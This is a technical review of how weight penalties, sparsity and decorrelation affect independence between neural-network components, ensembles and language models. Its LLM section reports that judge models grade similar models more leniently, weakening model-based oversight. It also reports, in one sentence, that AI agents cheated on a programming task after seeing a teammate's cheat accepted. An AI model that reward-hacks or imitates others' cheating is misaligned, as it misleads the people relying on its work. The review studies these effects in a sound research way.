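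The maze results are good evidence that the design helps an agent adapt, but poor evidence that it makes the sub-policies independent. The robot's four sub-policies started as copies of a single walking policy, so at first they shared almost all of their description. Further training made them differ, but nobody measured by how much. The competition also creates a new dependence, because when one sub-policy reads more, every other sub-policy's share of the reward falls. To remove a sub-policy safely, an engineer would have to check both that the others still worked when given control and that they took over in the right situations.

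### Choosing the components in advance

Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, assigned neurons to components, which none of the penalties described so far does. They divided networks of spiking neurons into communities, with one for each action, one to receive the inputs and a few to hold internal state. The agent takes the action whose community is most active.

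Their penalty acts on the description length of the network's activity, not of its weights. Whenever one neuron fires shortly after another that connects to it, the researchers count this as a step in a walk through the network. The number of bits needed to describe an average step is

$$L = q\,H(\mathcal{Q}) + \sum_i p_i\,H(\mathcal{P}_i)$$

The first term covers the bits needed to name the new community when the walk crosses into one. Crossings happen at rate $q$, and each needs $H(\mathcal{Q})$ bits. The second term covers the bits needed to name neurons and mark exits within each community $i$. If the walk enters four communities equally often, naming one takes 2 bits, so cutting crossings from 20% of steps to 5% reduces the first term from 0.4 bits to 0.1. The learning rule lowers $L$ by weakening connections that carry activity out of a community and strengthening those that keep it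 inside. It does not change the connections from the input community to the others, because the agent needs them to choose its actions.

This approach avoids the problem that L1 and L2 penalise a connection within a component as heavily as one between components. On a pole-balancing task, the rule raised the average return over training by 65 to 87 points, depending on the neuron model, compared with the same network without it. The rule also made the network's activity easier to compress. On two of the three neuron models, it did as well as removing all connections between communities except those from the input community.

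More separation did not always improve performance. Ramavarapu and colleagues compared the learned separation with complete separation and with a network that started with few connections between communities. Complete separation helped most when the agent had to swing up a two-link pendulum, but all three did about equally well at landing a simulated spacecraft. These comparisons measure performance, not how much the communities depend on one another. Even if most of a community's activity stays within it, the others could still depend on it, and only removing it would show whether they do.

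## Measurements of how similar separately trained models become

Some components do the same job, as when several networks vote on an agent's next move or one network checks another's choice. These networks usually come from separate training runs, so they share no weights or connections, but they can still make the same mistakes.

Suppose two networks each estimate the value of a move. Their errors average zero, have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of the two estimates then has an error variance of

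$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2\rho}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If the errors of $M$ networks each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\rho + (1-\rho)/M$. For two networks, this is 0.5 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.9 if $\rho = 0.8$. Five networks with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 0.2, but at $\rho = 0.8$ they only reduce it to 0.84, and no number of networks gets it below 0.8.

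### How a penalty can make separate models agree

Separately trained networks cannot reduce their description length by sharing a routine, as parts of a single network can. But a weight penalty can still make their errors more alike, because it pushes every training run towards the same simple solution.

For example, two linear models score a move by multiplying its horizontal and vertical offsets by one weight each and adding the results. The correct score is twice the horizontal offset, but both offsets are always 1 in training, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so a model that starts with weights (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), and one that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). A small L2 penalty removes the difference between each model's two weights, so both models end close to (1, 1). The table shows their scores when the offsets are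 1 and −1, for which the correct score is 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Small L2 penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty reduces the models' mean squared error from 8 to 4, but the average of their scores is no better. It also removes a useful warning, because the models' scores on the unfamiliar input no longer differ widely and instead match on a wrong answer. A small L1 penalty would leave these models far apart, because (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have the same sum of absolute weights.

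In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that combining networks is useful only if they disagree on some inputs. For squared error, the relationship is exact:

$$\text{ensemble error} = \text{average error} - \text{ambiguity}$$

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined, and its ambiguity is the average squared distance between each model's output and the combined output. The ensemble's error is the models' average error minus the ambiguity. In the table, the unpenalised models have an average error of 8 and an ambiguity of 4, so the ensemble's error is 4. A penalty therefore improves an ensemble only if it reduces the average error by more than it reduces the ambiguity.

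### Why less regularised members can make a better ensemble

*Learning with ensembles* (Sollich and Krogh, 1996) works out this trade-off exactly for linear networks with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$. The networks learn a linear rule from examples with Gaussian inputs and output noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The numbers of weights and examples grow together, with $\alpha$ examples per weight. Each network trains on a random fraction $1-c$ of the examples, or $\alpha' = (1-c)\alpha$ per weight.

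The solution uses the quantity

$$G(\alpha',\lambda) = \frac{1-\alpha'-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-\alpha'-\lambda)^2+4\lambda}}{2\lambda}$$

With $b = \lambda\, G(\alpha',\lambda)$ and no randomness in the training process itself, the errors follow from

$$E(a) = \frac{b^2 + \sigma^2(1-b)^2/a}{1-(1-b)^2/a}$$

Setting $a = \alpha'$ gives the error of one network. Setting $a = \alpha$ gives the part of the error that any two networks share, which is also the error of a very large ensemble. Dividing the shared part by the error of one network gives the correlation between two networks' errors. The table uses these formulas for a case with one example per weight, a noise variance of 0.2 and networks that each train on 73% of the data. The errors exclude the noise in the correct outputs.

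| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Error of one network | Correlation between errors | Error of a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

In this example, each increase in the weight penalty makes the errors of separately trained networks more dependent on one another. The best single network has $\lambda = 0.2$, equal to the noise variance, but the best ensemble consists of networks with $\lambda = 0.05$. These networks overfit in different ways, so averaging their outputs removes much of the resulting error.

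The advantage has strict conditions. Sollich and Krogh proved that the best fraction of data to withhold from each network is

$$c = \frac{1-\lambda/\sigma^2}{1+G(\alpha,\sigma^2)}$$

which is positive only when $\lambda$ is below $\sigma^2$. Above that value, giving the networks different data makes the ensemble worse. If all the networks train on all the data, they end up identical, because the L2 penalty leaves only one best solution. And even the best large ensemble in the table does no better than a single network with $\lambda = 0.2$ that trains on all the data, which also has an error of 0.36.

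An ensemble can beat the best single network when training itself is noisy, since averaging removes some of that noise. In one example that Sollich and Krogh calculated from their formula, an ensemble of ten networks with enough training noise beat the best single network even when every network trained on all the data. Their proof does not cover non-linear networks, but they expected most of their conclusions to hold at least roughly there.

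### Weight decay in larger networks

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea on modern networks. They tuned weight decay for either the best single network or the best ensemble, on image, graph, table and text classification tasks. The choice mainly affected calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Choosing when to stop training for the ensemble as a whole had clearer benefits. The gain from weaker regularisation therefore seems less dependable in practice than in the linear theory.

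Few experiments directly measure whether weight decay makes separately trained networks more alike. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) argues that weight decay reduces an ensemble's diversity by drawing all the networks towards small weights. But networks with closer weights can still behave less alike. *Iterative Averaging in the Quest for Best Test Error* (2020) found that with stronger weight decay, the average distance between the weights of snapshots from a single training run fell from 17.7 to 13.9, yet their predictions differed more. This is only indirect evidence about separate runs, because snapshots from one run share a history.

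*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compared image classifiers with copies that the researchers had perturbed during training. With weight decay, the internal representations of each pair diverged about as much as in the standard setting, and the pairs performed about as well as ensembles.

Weight decay may have a clearer effect on internal representations in simpler networks. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), separately trained linear autoencoders reliably placed the same data points close together when trained with weight decay. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues explains why, since the rotations that L2 leaves free do not change the distances between points. Starting from small weights or tying the encoder to the decoder also reliably produced this similarity, so weight decay is not required.

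### Models that settle on the same simple feature

Separate networks can share a preference for simple solutions without any weight penalty. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort images into two classes. Each image was made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a small photograph of an object or animal. In training, any one block was enough to identify the class. The researchers then randomised all but one block to test which blocks the networks used.

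They trained 32 networks from different random starting points and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the 32 on each test, where guessing would score 50%. The last row gives the accuracy of the same type of network when only that block was informative during training.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
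| Trained with one informative block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All the networks relied on the digit, although they could have learned to use any of the other blocks. If someone replaced the digit with one from the wrong class, nearly all 32 would make the same mistake, and a vote would not correct it. If a checker instead had three networks that used the other blocks, with the accuracies in the last row and independent errors, at least one of them would be right more than 99% of the time and so would disagree with the network misled by the digit.

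This result concerns the simplicity of what a network computes, not of its weights. Teney and colleagues call a feature simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can use it accurately. They attribute the preference for such features to training by gradient descent. Dropout raised the best accuracy on the other blocks only to between 53% and 55%, and penalties on the networks' gradients or output scores did not help. Penalising similarity between the models did lead some of them to use the other blocks. The comparison did not include an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights, so the result shows how strong the shared preference can be but not whether a weight penalty strengthens it.

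### Whether more disagreement would help

Even if a weight penalty makes large networks disagree less, that may not harm an ensemble of them. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with one larger network with equal overall performance. Both improved on a single small network, mostly on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Ensembles, including those that combined different architectures, were also no more robust to unfamiliar images than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar ones.

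Disagreement within the ensembles rose on unfamiliar images, but so did each network's own uncertainty. At the same level of individual uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. Using disagreement between copies as an alarm may therefore give an engineer little information beyond one network's own confidence.

A year later, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with loss terms that encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles, but it worsened 61% of 134 large-network ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. Discouraging disagreement worsened 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better.

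The difference arises because large classifiers are usually confident and correct, and disagreeing with a correct answer can only do harm. If three networks each give the right class a probability of 0.99 and a diversity term lowers one of these to 0.69, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.89. The researchers found that encouraging disagreement affected many predictions that would otherwise have been right. Large ensembles that predicted numbers instead of classes could still benefit, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

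These experiments varied the size and architecture of the networks and how strongly training directly pushed them to disagree, but not the strength of weight decay. They suggest that a penalty that makes networks more alike can still improve the accuracy of a vote if it also makes each network more accurate. A checker has a different purpose, because it is useful only when the first network is wrong.

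### Correlated errors among language models

Large language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. The following comparisons did not vary a weight penalty, and the models differ in training data, size, architecture and much else. The results therefore show only which other sources of dependence remain when models are trained separately.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

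On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture, after controlling for the other factors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. For instance, if the official answer is wrong, two good models will tend to give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

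Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, taking account of the probability they give each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate on questions with four options would agree about 81% of the time. If they agreed 90% of the time instead, $\kappa$ would be 0.46. Among 130 models, similarity to models from other developers increased with accuracy.

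Such similarity matters when one model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and found that each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

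The variance formula applies directly to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. If the three models had equal error variances, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance by 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

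Voting has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer. Correlated errors only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because a vote that gives weaker models equal weight can do so even when their errors are independent.

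Models can also become dependent on one another by interacting after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that, although no model's weights changed, 94% of AI agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

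## Sparse weights in language models

In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI directly restricted the complexity of language models' weights by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models perform simple tasks with far fewer connections than ordinary models use. But two small sets of connections can still overlap, and there is much less evidence about overlap than about size.

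### Holding most weights at zero

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and its MLP blocks, made of neurons, process each position separately. Both read from and write to a set of shared channels called the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, their algorithm kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights it kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language task, but these gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

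The method fixes L0, the number of nonzero weights, but not the length of a full description, which must also record where those weights are. If the total number of weights doubles while L0 stays the same, each nonzero weight needs about one extra bit for its position. Yet when Gao and colleagues enlarged their models while holding L0 fixed, the models predicted code better and used smaller circuits.

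### Finding the circuit for a task

A circuit is a part of the network that can perform one task on its own. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or removes each node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. To remove a node, they froze it at its average activation. They trained the mask to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, seeking the smallest circuit that reached a target loss of 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

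The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One signals that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model chooses.

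### Smaller circuits and what they cost

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in dense models, averaged over the tasks. Some of this difference may come from how connections are counted. If a circuit keeps 20 neurons and 20 channels that they read from, a dense model has 400 connections between them. A model with 1% as many nonzero weights, placed at random, would have about four. Sparse training therefore lowers the count even if each task needs as many nodes as before.

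A replication that counted nodes partly answers this objection. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for choosing a pronoun that matches a name, and for a harder version of that task with two names. For deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

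Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion elsewhere, and scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the matrix units. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser also made the models worse at predicting code. The researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

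Later researchers have looked for ways to simplify already trained models using less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a language model's weights as sparse factors and finds smaller circuits. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept the original loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters while using only about 0.4% of the attention links between tokens. Their penalty restricts which tokens exchange information but leaves the weights dense.

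### Circuits that the model may not use

Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the full model. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task.

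In the task with two names, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it was not relying on that shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

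Part of the problem is a step that rescales activity inside the network. When pruning removes most nodes, total activity falls, and the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Drori found that holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, though it did not always make them generalise better. These results count against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training separates functions. They also make comparisons of circuits less reliable, because the circuits found for two tasks could appear separate even if the model uses the same neurons for both.

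### More readable weights and neurons

Sparse models also seem easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues studied the circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested and worked out that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

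Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the readability of individual weights. They removed each weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

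A neuron can have several uses even when its input weights are readable. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules describe these weights, including some for numbers with one, two and three digits. An engineer could perhaps change one weight without affecting the others, but removing the neuron would affect every kind of number.

Neurons can also be readable in a model with many weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The more readable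 model had eight times as many MLP weights as the ordinary one.

### Whether the circuits overlap less

An engineer who wants to change one function without disturbing another needs to know whether circuits for different tasks share parts. Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as disentangled because they are small and because ablating one severely damages its own task, but neither fact shows how ablation affects the other 19 tasks. They also acknowledge that nodes often help with other tasks, especially on harder tasks, though much less than in dense models.

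The connection counts hint at how much else depends on a circuit. The four main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the other 32 may do little, but an engineer who edited those parts would have to check them all. In the list-nesting circuit, six channels have 283 such connections.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, directly measured the overlap between circuits in Gao and colleagues' models for two tasks, closing strings and choosing between `else` and `elif`. They defined overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. As the number of nonzero weights fell, overlap rose between the circuits for the two tasks, and by a similar amount between circuits for differently worded versions of the string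 task. Wu and colleagues suggest that each neuron in the sparser models may serve a larger number of unrelated functions.

This is the most relevant evidence on sparse language models, and it goes against the idea that sparsity separates functions. But it is weak evidence. It covers two tasks, and the connections in Wu and colleagues' circuits join whole modules, such as attention heads. Two tasks can use the same pair of modules while relying on different weights inside them. Chance matters too. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $f$ of the available connections, their expected overlap is about

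$$\frac{f}{2-f}$$

which is 0.5% when $f$ is 1% and 5.3% when $f$ is 10%. If sparse training left fewer modules doing useful work, each circuit would take up a larger share of them, and overlap would rise even if the tasks were no more related.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) controlled for this kind of effect in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained vision transformer's weights, then retrained it to recover accuracy. The weights' tendency to form groups, measured relative to shuffled weights, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. The circuit for recognising one class had about a third as many weights at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network had fewer. Circuits grew slightly when measured in nodes, from 15.0% of the network to just under 16%. Although pruning made the wiring more modular, it did not make the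 circuits overlap less: nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits made up 17.7% of an average circuit before pruning, 18.4% at 70% pruning and 19.7% at 90%.

Training with sparse weights from the start might work better, because the network could organise its computation around the limit. The small transformer that Shi and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty may have done this.

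### Ablating one circuit and testing the others

A better test would ablate the circuit for each task and measure the damage to all the others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in dense language models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

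$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose the circuits, so ablating another task's circuit was almost as harmful as ablating the task's own. For circuits made of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points, and circuits for most pairs of tasks hardly overlapped. The same dense models can therefore look entangled or fairly separate depending on the size of the units, which is another reason to be cautious about the module-level overlap in sparse models.

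The neuron circuits were less complete, however, containing only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example. This was because different examples of the same task relied on different neurons. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that their sparse models still used different circuits for different phrasings of one task, so repairing the circuit for one phrasing might leave the fault in place for another.

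The gap also doesn't show how much ablating a circuit damages other tasks. If ablating a task's own circuit lowers its score by 80 points and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 50, the gap is 30. The gap is also 30 if the drops are 30 and 0, but only then could an engineer remove the other circuit safely. A test of sparse models should therefore report the damage to other tasks separately and compare it with the damage from ablating random nodes. It should also compare sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss, using circuits that reproduce their models equally well. Gao and colleagues released their models and circuits, and their 20 tasks would give 380 ordered pairs of tasks to test.

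### Weight decay and the rank of attention

Most language models are trained with ordinary weight decay, which leaves almost all weights nonzero but can simplify them in another way. An attention head decides which tokens to attend to by multiplying two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys. The rank of the product is the number of independent directions along which the head can compare tokens. If the product is $W = AB$, the smallest L2 penalty on the two factors is

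$$\min_{AB=W}\big(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\big) = 2\sum_i s_i$$

where the singular values $s_i$ measure the strength of each direction in $W$. L2 on the factors therefore acts like L1 on these strengths and can push the weak ones to zero. In the linear autoencoders of Kunin and colleagues, L2 removed weak directions for the same reason.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, confirmed that weight decay lowers the rank of the query-key product and of the product that determines what a head copies. They found that low rank can harm language modelling, and that setting weight decay separately for attention layers can help. The size of the effect depends on the setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports nearly full rank at the default strength of 0.1, while a strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank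 of the query-key product.

Lower rank does not by itself make functions more or less separate. Suppose one attention head finds both opening quotation marks and earlier uses of a variable name. Each function can have its own direction if two are available, but if only one is left, the functions must share it or one of them is lost. If the removed directions carried only noise, however, the functions stay as separate as they were.

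### Weight decay and the packing of features

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This is called superposition, and it makes functions interfere, because activity in one feature looks like weak activity in others. For $n$ features of equal length in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two different features is at least

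$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.009. If ten other features are active at full strength with random signs, the noise they add to a typical feature has a standard deviation of about 0.3.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control the amount of packing in a toy model. With weak decay, the model represented nearly all the features, so they had to overlap. With strong decay, the share it represented fell to about $m/n$, or 10% in this example, which left room for each remaining feature to have its own direction. Interference fell because the model dropped most of the features. Soligo and colleagues' grid agents similarly became more modular when they stopped using the positions of obstacles.

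In a full transformer, weight decay's effects on packing and rank could work against each other. If the 1,000 features had to pass through an attention matrix whose rank fell from 100 to 50, the minimum average squared overlap would roughly double, to 0.019. If weight decay also cut the number of features to 50, the minimum would be zero. The toy model has no attention layers, and the studies of attention measured only rank and performance, so they do not show which effect is stronger in a language model.

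## Methods that act on dependence directly, and their use in modular AI systems

A weight penalty separates an agent's components only as a side effect, when separate components need smaller, fewer or shorter connections. A designer can instead penalise dependence directly in the training loss, or control which data can change which weights. These methods target different kinds of dependence, and reducing one kind can increase another.

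### Penalising correlated activity

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, penalised covariance between the hidden units of image classifiers. For a batch of $N$ examples, their penalty, DeCov, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (h_i^n-\mu_i)(h_j^n-\mu_j)$$

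where $h_i^n$ is the activity of unit $i$ on example $n$ and $\mu_i$ is that unit's average activity. The penalty needs no labels and is zero when no two units tend to rise and fall together.

One of their experiments resembles an agent with two decision components. A network identified two handwritten digits placed side by side, using the same 500 hidden units for both answers. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9. In testing, the digits were unrelated, so a network that had learned to use one digit as a clue to the other would make mistakes.

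| Training | Test accuracy, left digit | Test accuracy, right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither DeCov nor dropout | 97.94% | 96.75% |
| Best weight decay | 97.86% | 96.21% |
| Dropout | 98.45% | 97.39% |
| DeCov | 98.74% | 97.99% |

DeCov helped most with the right digit, where the misleading clue was stronger. Tuning weight decay did not help with either digit. This experiment is a rare direct comparison between a weight penalty and a penalty on dependence, although the researchers measured accuracy and did not ablate the units used for either answer.

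Low covariance does not guarantee separate components. Suppose the grid agent's horizontal and vertical offsets each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The DeCov penalty is 0.25 if each unit encodes one offset, but zero if one unit encodes their sum and the other their difference, scaled to keep the total variance the same. The penalty is therefore lower when each unit mixes both axes. It also does not measure non-linear dependence. For example, an offset that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability has zero covariance with its own square, even though it completely determines that square. Finally, a network can lower the penalty just by shrinking its activations, since halving them all divides the penalty by 16 and leaves the correlations unchanged.

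Xie and Hou (2021), in *MMIM*, dealt with non-linear dependence by penalising the mutual information among all the units in a layer, also called total correlation. On images of clothing, this term alone raised a fully connected network's accuracy from 89.15% to 90.1%. However, they had to estimate the mutual information with a neural network and reported only accuracy, so it is unclear how independent the units became. Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with an Ensemble-Based Decorrelation Method*, divided each hidden layer into groups and penalised covariance between the groups. If the groups match the components, this is closer to what an engineer wants, because units within one component can still work together.

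DeCov helped less on larger tasks. On a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it raised one network's accuracy only from 58.67% to 58.85%, and for another network dropout alone usually worked better. Cogswell and colleagues had to search for a suitable penalty strength on each dataset, and adding DeCov to already trained networks brought no benefit. According to *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016), methods of this kind are rare in large-scale image recognition because they require considerable extra computation for small gains.

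### Rewarding disagreement in an ensemble

Negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao developed in the 1990s, targets the errors of networks that vote or average their answers. If network $i$ outputs $F_i$, the average output is $\bar F$ and the correct answer is $y$, the network's loss is

$$L_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i-y)^2 + \lambda\,(F_i-\bar F)\sum_{j\neq i}(F_j-\bar F)$$

The second term is negative when the other networks deviate from the average in the opposite direction, so the loss rewards disagreement. Holding the average and the other outputs fixed, the gradient for $F_i$ simplifies to

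$$(1-\lambda)(F_i-y)+\lambda(\bar F-y)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, each network learns from its own error, as in separate training. With $\lambda = 1$, each learns only from the error of the average. Two networks could then output 12 and −8 when the correct answer is 2, and neither would change, because their average is right. Removing either network would leave an error of 10.

Negative correlation learning can therefore make the networks' errors less correlated while making the networks more functionally dependent on one another. It also links their training, since each network's update uses the outputs of all the others. That may suit an ensemble that will always stay together, but it is a poor way to train a checker that must be right when the first network is wrong. Nor does it reliably improve accuracy, since similar rewards worsened most of the large-network ensembles that Abe and colleagues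 trained.

### Rewarding separate clusters of weights

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, changed the wiring directly. They divided the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into matching clusters and measured clusterability, the share of the squared weights that stays inside a cluster:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

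Halving every weight leaves $C$ unchanged, so this is not a complexity penalty. Unlike L1 and L2, it distinguishes connections within clusters from connections between them. The designer chooses only the number and size of the clusters, and can assign neurons to them arbitrarily because hidden neurons have no fixed roles before training.

Ordinary training produced little of this structure. When an algorithm searched for two clusters in a network trained on small photographs, $C$ was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. With the new loss, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly, and all its matrices were fully clustered. Filan and colleagues had earlier trained small fully connected networks with another loss term that rewards clusters, and the networks lost little accuracy.

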